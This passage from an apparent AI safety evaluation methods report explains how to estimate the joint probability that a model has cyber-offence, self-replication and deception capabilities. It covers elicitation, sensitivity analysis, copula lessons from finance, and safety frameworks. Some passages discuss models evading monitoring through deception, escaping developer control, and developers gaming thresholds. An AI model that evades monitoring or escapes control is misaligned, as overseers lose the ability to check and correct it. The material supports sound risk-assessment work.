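The most important requirement is to test the same version of the model in every domain, with the same tools, number of attempts and token budget. Two versions of Mythos Preview shared that name, but the older one succeeded in 3 of ten attempts at one simulation and the newer one in 6. If a cyber score comes from the newer version and a replication score from the older one, a joint probability based on them describes neither version. A smaller budget in one domain can also make a model look more specialised than it is. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on AISI's simulations kept rising with computing effort and showed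 no plateau.

Evaluators should publish results for every run and task, with sensitive details removed. For each run, an outside assessor needs to know the model version, the budget, where the model started, which stages it passed and why it stopped. Average progress isn't enough, because models with the same average can have very different completion rates. A model that averages 16 of 32 steps would complete about 22% of its runs if every step were equally hard, but none if it always stopped after step 16. Evaluators should also report how many runs were unfinished. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy covers completed runs, and such a record can overstate a model's ability if the missing runs ended because the model ran out of time or money.

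Evaluators should supplement full runs by testing each stage from a supplied starting point. If a model passes the fourth stage 80% of the time from the supplied starting point but only 50% of the time when it gets there by itself, the transition from the earlier stages is probably lowering its success rate. If it does better when it gets there by itself, the runs that reach the fourth stage are probably the ones that were already going well.

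The choice of starting point can change the estimate a lot. For the program-editing task in *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, the milestone estimate was 0.1% when the second stage began from the model's own poor work on the first, and 4.3% when it began from a human-written solution. The real rate under strict grading was 1%. Evaluators can run both versions and use the difference as a rough measure of how much the model's chance of success falls when it has to continue from its own work instead of a human's.

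The main grade should depend on the final outcome, whatever the stages show, so that reaching it by an unexpected route counts as a success. Evaluators should also decide on the number of runs beforehand, because the limit of 3/n isn't valid if they stop testing as soon as the results look reassuring.

When a task needs three capabilities, evaluators can look for the main obstacle by supplying the result of one capability at a time. Suppose a model completes a task that needs hacking, replication and deception in 4% of runs. It completes the task in 6% of runs when evaluators give it the network access it would otherwise have to gain by hacking, and in 35% when they switch off the monitoring it would otherwise have to evade by deception. Deception is then the main obstacle, and the next tests should focus on whether better elicitation would remove it.

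## Checking the estimate and stating it

Every method of estimating a joint probability relies partly on judgement. Before reporting an estimate, the assessor should check how much it changes when the inputs change.

### Varying the inputs

In the running example, the marginal probabilities are 0.30 for cyber offence, 0.20 for self-replication and 0.10 for deception. With a latent correlation of 0.5, the probability of all three is 0.039.

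The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at these values. The correlation range covers about the values that are still plausible after finding a correlation of 0.7 across 12 models. The low and high marginals come from the earlier table on elicitation.

| Input changed | Range of the input | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Latent correlation | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.016 to 0.090 |
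| Deception | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.023 to 0.071 |
| Self-replication | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.026 to 0.058 |
| Cyber offence | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.033 to 0.049 |
| All three marginals together | as above | 0.014 to 0.17 |

The joint estimate depends more on the correlation between the capabilities than on the probability of any single one. Tripling the probability of cyber offence has little effect, because a model with the other two capabilities probably has that one already. But changing all three probabilities together affects the estimate more than changing the correlation does, and if elicitation was weak, all three would need to be raised.

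An assessor who is unsure whether elicitation was adequate or weak can calculate the joint probability for each case and average the two, weighted by how likely each case is. The earlier example used a probability of 0.25 for weak elicitation. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about that number, so the table below also includes results for 0.05 and 0.50.

| Probability of weak elicitation | Marginals | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
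|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22, 0.12, 0.06 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.053 |
| 0.25 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| 0.50 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.14 |

The central estimate has risen from 0.039 to 0.052. The correlation of 0.5 describes how capabilities occur together across models, and doubt about the tests adds further dependence. A single latent correlation of a little over 0.6, with the original marginals, would give the same result.

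Across this table, the two inputs matter about equally. Moving either from its lowest to its highest value multiplies the joint probability by 2.5 to 6. Evaluators can repeat the tests with better tools and a larger budget within weeks, while a better estimate of the correlation needs results from dozens of distinct models. Repeating the tests is the better first step, both because it is easier and because about 80% of the 0.052 comes from the possibility that elicitation was weak.

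### Why the prior on the correlation has to be reported

Suppose two assessors see the same evaluation scores, which have a correlation of 0.7 across models. The first thinks one underlying ability drives most capabilities, and expected a latent correlation of 0.8. The second thinks developers train each capability separately, and expected 0.3. Each holds that view about as firmly as if it came from 19 models. (On the scale of Fisher's transformation, both priors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.25.)

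| Models tested | First assessor's correlation | Probability of all three | Second assessor's correlation | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.074 | 0.36 | 0.026 |
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.071 | 0.47 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.064 | 0.66 | 0.056 |

With 12 models, the assessors' estimates still differ by a factor of two, and a reader who sees only one would not know that it mostly reflects a prior. With 100 independent models, the estimates nearly agree, but no published dataset on dangerous capabilities is close to that size.

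When an assessor has no data, the estimate comes entirely from the prior, even if the prior is flat. Treating every latent correlation from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an average joint probability of about 0.045, more than seven times the value under independence. That may still be a sensible estimate.

### A test on medical predictions

Doctors face a similar problem when estimating how likely a patient is to develop two conditions. Martin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) compared six ways of making such predictions in *Clinical Prediction Models to Predict the Risk of Multiple Binary Outcomes*. Two assume that the outcomes are independent once the patient's characteristics are known. One fits a separate model for each outcome and multiplies the predicted risks. The other, stacked regression, also uses information from each outcome's model to predict the other outcome, then multiplies the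 resulting risks.

The remaining four methods allow for dependence:

- A classifier chain predicts one outcome, then uses it to predict the next, and averages over the possible orders.
- Multinomial regression treats every combination of outcomes as its own category.
- Multivariate logistic regression adds a correlation term to the product of the two risks.
- A Bayesian probit model uses correlated normal variables, like the probit model described earlier.

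Martin and colleagues simulated 5,000 patients with two outcomes, which affected 29% and 23% of them, and fitted all six methods. They then tested the predictions on 10,000 new patients. They repeated this process 100 times at each of five levels of residual correlation, the latent correlation left after accounting for the patients' characteristics.

| Residual correlation | Phi coefficient | Patients with both outcomes |
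|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 8.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 11.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 13.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 16.1% |

All six methods predicted each separate outcome well at every level of correlation. Multiplying the predictions gives a joint risk of about 6.5% on average whatever the correlation, so it underestimates the joint risk by about 40% at a correlation of 0.5 and 60% at 0.95. Three of the four methods that allow for dependence stayed accurate throughout. The fourth, multivariate logistic regression, became less accurate above 0.5 because its correlation term has the same limits as the phi coefficient. Results were similar when the outcomes were rarer, at 6% and 5%.

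Multiplication ranked patients from low to high risk about as well as the other methods did, but its risk estimates were too low. It may therefore be adequate for an assessor who only wants to know which of several AI models is most dangerous, but it can badly mislead one who compares the result with a fixed limit.

Martin and colleagues also used records of 24,459 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They predicted acute kidney injury, which occurred in 16.1% of cases, and a stay of at least five days, which occurred in 20.3%. Both occurred in 4.46% of cases, compared with the 3.3% expected if they were independent. The outcomes were only weakly correlated (phi coefficient 0.08), but the two methods that multiply the separate risks significantly underestimated the joint risk.

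The direction of the error should carry over to AI models, because it follows from the arithmetic of positive dependence. The finding that accurate marginals are no evidence of an accurate joint probability should carry over too. The ranking of the methods is less likely to. Martin and colleagues had thousands of independent patients and only two outcomes, and they say that smaller samples need further research. Among 30 AI models with a joint probability of 0.039, an evaluator would expect about one with all three capabilities and would have a 30% chance of finding none, so there would be almost no data for multinomial regression to estimate that category. An evaluator also has to infer whether a model meets a threshold, whereas doctors can observe whether a patient had a kidney injury.

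The prior also matters more with AI models. In their probit model, Martin and colleagues used a flat prior on the correlation from −1 to 1, and suggested that 0 to 1 would suit most medical uses better. The choice makes little difference with 5,000 patients but could change the answer substantially with a dozen models.

### The Gaussian copula in credit markets

The best-known failure of a joint probability estimate involved the same dependence model as the running example. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools many loans or bonds and divides the losses among slices called tranches. Investors in the lowest tranche take the first losses, while those in the highest lose money only if a large share of the pool defaults. The value of the highest tranche therefore depends on the probability that many defaults happen together.

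*The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the model to the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, who developed it between 1987 and 1991 for a firm that wanted to help banks swap loans. Vasicek had almost no data on how defaults were related, and he chose the multivariate normal distribution because it was the most familiar. J.P. Morgan used the same framework in its CreditMetrics software in 1997. David X. Li then extended it to the timing of defaults by borrowing copulas from actuaries, who used them to model how the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying.

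Vasicek's formula for a large pool of loans shows how much the probability of extreme outcomes depends on the correlation. If every loan has a 2% chance of default, the expected loss is 2% of the pool at any correlation. But the probability that more than a fifth of the loans default is about 0.004% with a latent correlation of 0.1, 0.7% with 0.3, and 2.5% with 0.6. The marginal probabilities matter even more. If each loan's chance of default turns out to be 10% instead of 2%, the probability at a correlation of 0.3 rises from 0.7% to about 15%.

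Both inputs, the default probabilities and the correlations between defaults, were wrong in the market for CDOs backed by mortgage securities. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report in *A device for being able to book P&L* that the rating agencies had little data and set the correlations largely by judgement. In 2001, Standard & Poor's used a correlation of 0.3 for two securities based on the same kind of mortgage, the same value as for two companies in one industry. The default probabilities came from a period when house prices rose almost continuously and there was only one relatively mild recession. When house prices fell, defaults became more common and more strongly correlated. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these CDOs, and the insurer AIG lost $33 billion.

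People still dispute how much the formula itself was to blame. In *Recipe for Disaster*, a widely read *Wired* article, Salmon (2009) called Li's formula instrumental in the losses and argued that people largely ignored warnings about its limits because it was making so much money. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) faults the mathematicians who built and priced CDOs for not understanding the assets or the model well enough to use it safely.

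Others place more of the blame on the inputs. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) repeats the criticism that the correlation came from a short period of rising house prices, but considers it unfair to blame only the modellers. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical models in finance, says the negative publicity about Li's work may be misplaced because research on credit models was much broader.

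Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009) give the fullest defence in *Credit Models and the Crisis*. They point out that specialists, including themselves, had published warnings about the model by 2006. They also criticise traders for replacing the 7,750 pairwise correlations in a standard pool of 125 companies with a single number. For mortgage CDOs, they think the main problem was the data, which fraud sometimes distorted. As modellers, they had an interest in blaming the data, but their earlier warnings are on record.

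MacKenzie and Spears give a more convincing account because they distinguish between the model's users. They draw on 114 interviews, 29 of them from before the crisis. Modellers at investment banks knew the formula was flawed and kept using it, partly because accountants accepted its results when deciding how much profit a trader could claim. Those banks' trading desks lost money, but not enough to bring the banks down. The largest losses came from mortgage CDOs that the rating agencies had assessed. MacKenzie and Spears attribute those losses less to Li's formula than to the default data, the correlations, and the agencies' practice of having separate teams rate the mortgage securities and the CDOs built from them.

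They also found that people exploited the ratings deliberately. Some interviewees had used software to find the highest-yielding pools that would still get a top rating, which in practice were the riskiest. A joint probability that decides whether a developer can release a model would create a similar incentive. The developer could look for test settings, thresholds or a correlation that would bring the estimate just below the limit.

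The formula was part of the problem, since normal distributions make joint extremes rarer than some alternatives do. If the model had been right, one correlation would have fitted the market prices of every tranche of a CDO, but traders always needed a higher one for the top tranche than for the middle ones. An AI assessor can look for the same warning sign by estimating the latent correlation at several pass marks. If the correlation keeps rising with the pass mark, and enough AI systems have been tested to rule out chance, a normal model fitted to ordinary scores will underestimate how often the most dangerous capabilities occur together.

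### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can start with checks that need no new data. The joint probability must lie within the Fréchet bounds, and the probability of all three capabilities can't exceed the probability of any two of them. No conditional probability can be above 1, and the correlation matrix must be valid.

Next, the reviewer can repeat the calculation with a second dependence model. In the running example, switching to the t copula barely changes the estimate, but the shared-cause model gives 0.033 or 0.052, depending on whether the cause accounts for 30% or 50% of the cases in which the AI system can deceive. A developer who would act at 0.05 needs to know about the higher result.

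If there are enough scores, the reviewer can fit the dependence model to older AI models and predict how many newer ones will meet every threshold. The high thresholds in the running example are poorly suited to this test. Among 20 new models, the chance that none meets all three is 0.45 with a latent correlation of 0.5 and 0.89 under independence, so finding none would hardly distinguish the two. Lower thresholds that about half of the models meet work better. The expected number of models that meet all three is then 5 with a correlation of 0.5, compared with 2.5 under independence. The reviewer should hold out whole model families, because a near-copy of a model in the data is too easy to predict. Good predictions at lower thresholds don't guarantee good ones at the dangerous levels.

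The estimate can also be checked against end-to-end tests. Suppose the assessor gave a probability of 0.12 that the model meets both the cyber and replication thresholds, and assumed that such a model completes the combined task in 40% of runs. The chance of at least one success in five runs should then be 0.12 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 0.11. One model's result can't confirm or refute this. But if the assessor makes the same prediction for 20 unrelated models, about two should succeed at least once. If six do, the predictions are probably too low, because six or more would succeed only about 2% of the time if the predictions were right.

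Some common errors have recognisable symptoms:

| Error | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Multiplying marginals that are positively dependent | Predictions are accurate for each domain, but too few models are predicted to meet all the thresholds |
| Entering a phi coefficient as a latent correlation | The model doesn't reproduce the pair probabilities that the phi came from |
| Pooling runs from different models | The correlation changes sharply when the reviewer separates the runs by model |
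| Counting near-copies as separate models | The confidence interval becomes much wider with one entry per base model |
| Counting the general trend twice | The correlation falls when the reviewer adjusts for release date |
| Overlooking weak elicitation | Scores in several domains rise together with a larger budget |
| Using different versions or budgets across domains | The reviewer can't trace all the marginals to one system |

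A drop in the correlation after adjusting for release date can have more than one cause. For example, the remaining differences between models may be mostly noise.

### A reporting template

A report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation with different assumptions. For the running example, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One named model version, with the same tools and token budget in every domain |
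| Threshold events | The stated levels for cyber offence, self-replication and deception |
| Meaning of the probability | The assessor's credence that this version meets all three thresholds |
| Marginals | 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, with the test results and priors behind each |
| Fréchet bounds | 0 to 0.10 with these marginals |
| Elicitation | A 0.25 probability that it was weak, with 0.05 and 0.50 as alternatives |
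| Dependence model | One-factor probit, calculated separately for adequate and weak elicitation |
| Latent correlation | 0.5, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Source of the correlation | Judgement based on general benchmarks, with no data on these three domains together |
| Joint probability | 0.05, with a range of 0.009 to 0.14 |
| Second model | A shared cause gives 0.033 to 0.052 |
| End-to-end test | None for all three capabilities |
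| Most useful next step | Repeat the tests with better tools and a larger budget |

The top of the range is above 0.10 because it uses a higher marginal probability for deception, 0.15. The range covers the combinations of inputs that the assessor tried. It isn't a 95% interval, and the report should make that clear.

In a summary for decision-makers, the assessor could write: "We think there is about a 5% chance that this model meets all three thresholds. Reasonable changes to our assumptions give estimates from 1% to 14%. The estimate depends mainly on whether our tests missed capabilities and on how closely these capabilities are related, which nobody has measured directly." Reporting 5.2% would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

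### When per-domain results are enough

An assessor can often skip most of this work. If all the marginal probabilities are very high, the lower bound on the joint probability is high too. With three marginals of 0.95, the joint probability is at least 0.85, and few decisions would depend on how far above 0.85 it is.

Per-domain results are also enough if one capability is almost certainly absent. A developer who acts at a joint probability of 0.01 needn't estimate any correlations if the probability of deception is 0.005. But that estimate has to account for the possibility that elicitation was weak. If there is a 0.25 chance that it was, and a 0.25 chance of deception in that case, weak elicitation alone adds about 0.06 to the probability of deception.

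The correlation doesn't matter if the whole range of possible joint probabilities is on one side of the level at which the developer would act. In the running example, a developer who would act only above 0.20 doesn't need the correlation, because the joint probability can't exceed the marginal probability of deception, which is just 0.15 even with a 0.50 probability of weak elicitation.

At other levels, the dependence between the capabilities affects the decision. A developer who acts at 0.01 should act here, since eight of the nine combinations in the elicitation table are above that level and the ninth is only just below it. Multiplying the marginals would have given 0.006 and led to the opposite decision. For a developer who acts at 0.05, the central estimate is almost exactly at that level, and the range extends well above and below it. That developer needs better elicitation or an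 end-to-end test, or has to decide what to do while the answer is unknown.

### Regulation and developers' own thresholds

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should model systemic risks. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. As Jackson and colleagues note, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and researchers don't agree on which methods qualify. A developer could therefore include a joint probability in its risk modelling, but the Code doesn't clearly require one.

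Developers' frameworks mostly set thresholds one domain at a time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks. The most common domains were biological weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research, and only some frameworks covered autonomous replication or deception. Google DeepMind comes closest to considering combinations. It defines its critical levels by identifying the main paths to severe harm and then the minimal set of capabilities each path requires, but it still groups the levels by type of risk.

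A joint probability is of limited use to a developer that hasn't said how much risk it will accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues want developers to state a maximum probability for a given level of harm and use risk modelling to derive capability thresholds from it. Joint probabilities would fit into the risk modelling when causing a harm requires several capabilities.

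The case for keeping separate thresholds is strong because some harms, such as biological misuse, need only one dangerous capability. Outsiders can also check separate thresholds more easily, since these don't depend on a correlation that the developer could choose in its own favor.

Separate thresholds for each capability can also cover combinations. The joint probability never exceeds any of the marginals, so a developer who acts whenever any one marginal passes 0.05 will have acted by the time the joint probability does. This works only if the combination requires the same capability levels as the separate thresholds, and if the safeguards for one domain also help against the combination. For example, a filter that blocks users' requests for hacking help may do little to stop a system that hacks and replicates on its own initiative.

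Existing thresholds don't cover combinations that are dangerous at lower levels. A model with moderate hacking, replication and deception skills might stay below every separate threshold and still be able to escape its developer's control. Developers could add a tier for the combination and keep the existing thresholds. The Code seems to allow this. According to the text METR quotes, developers should define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may include risk estimates in the definitions.
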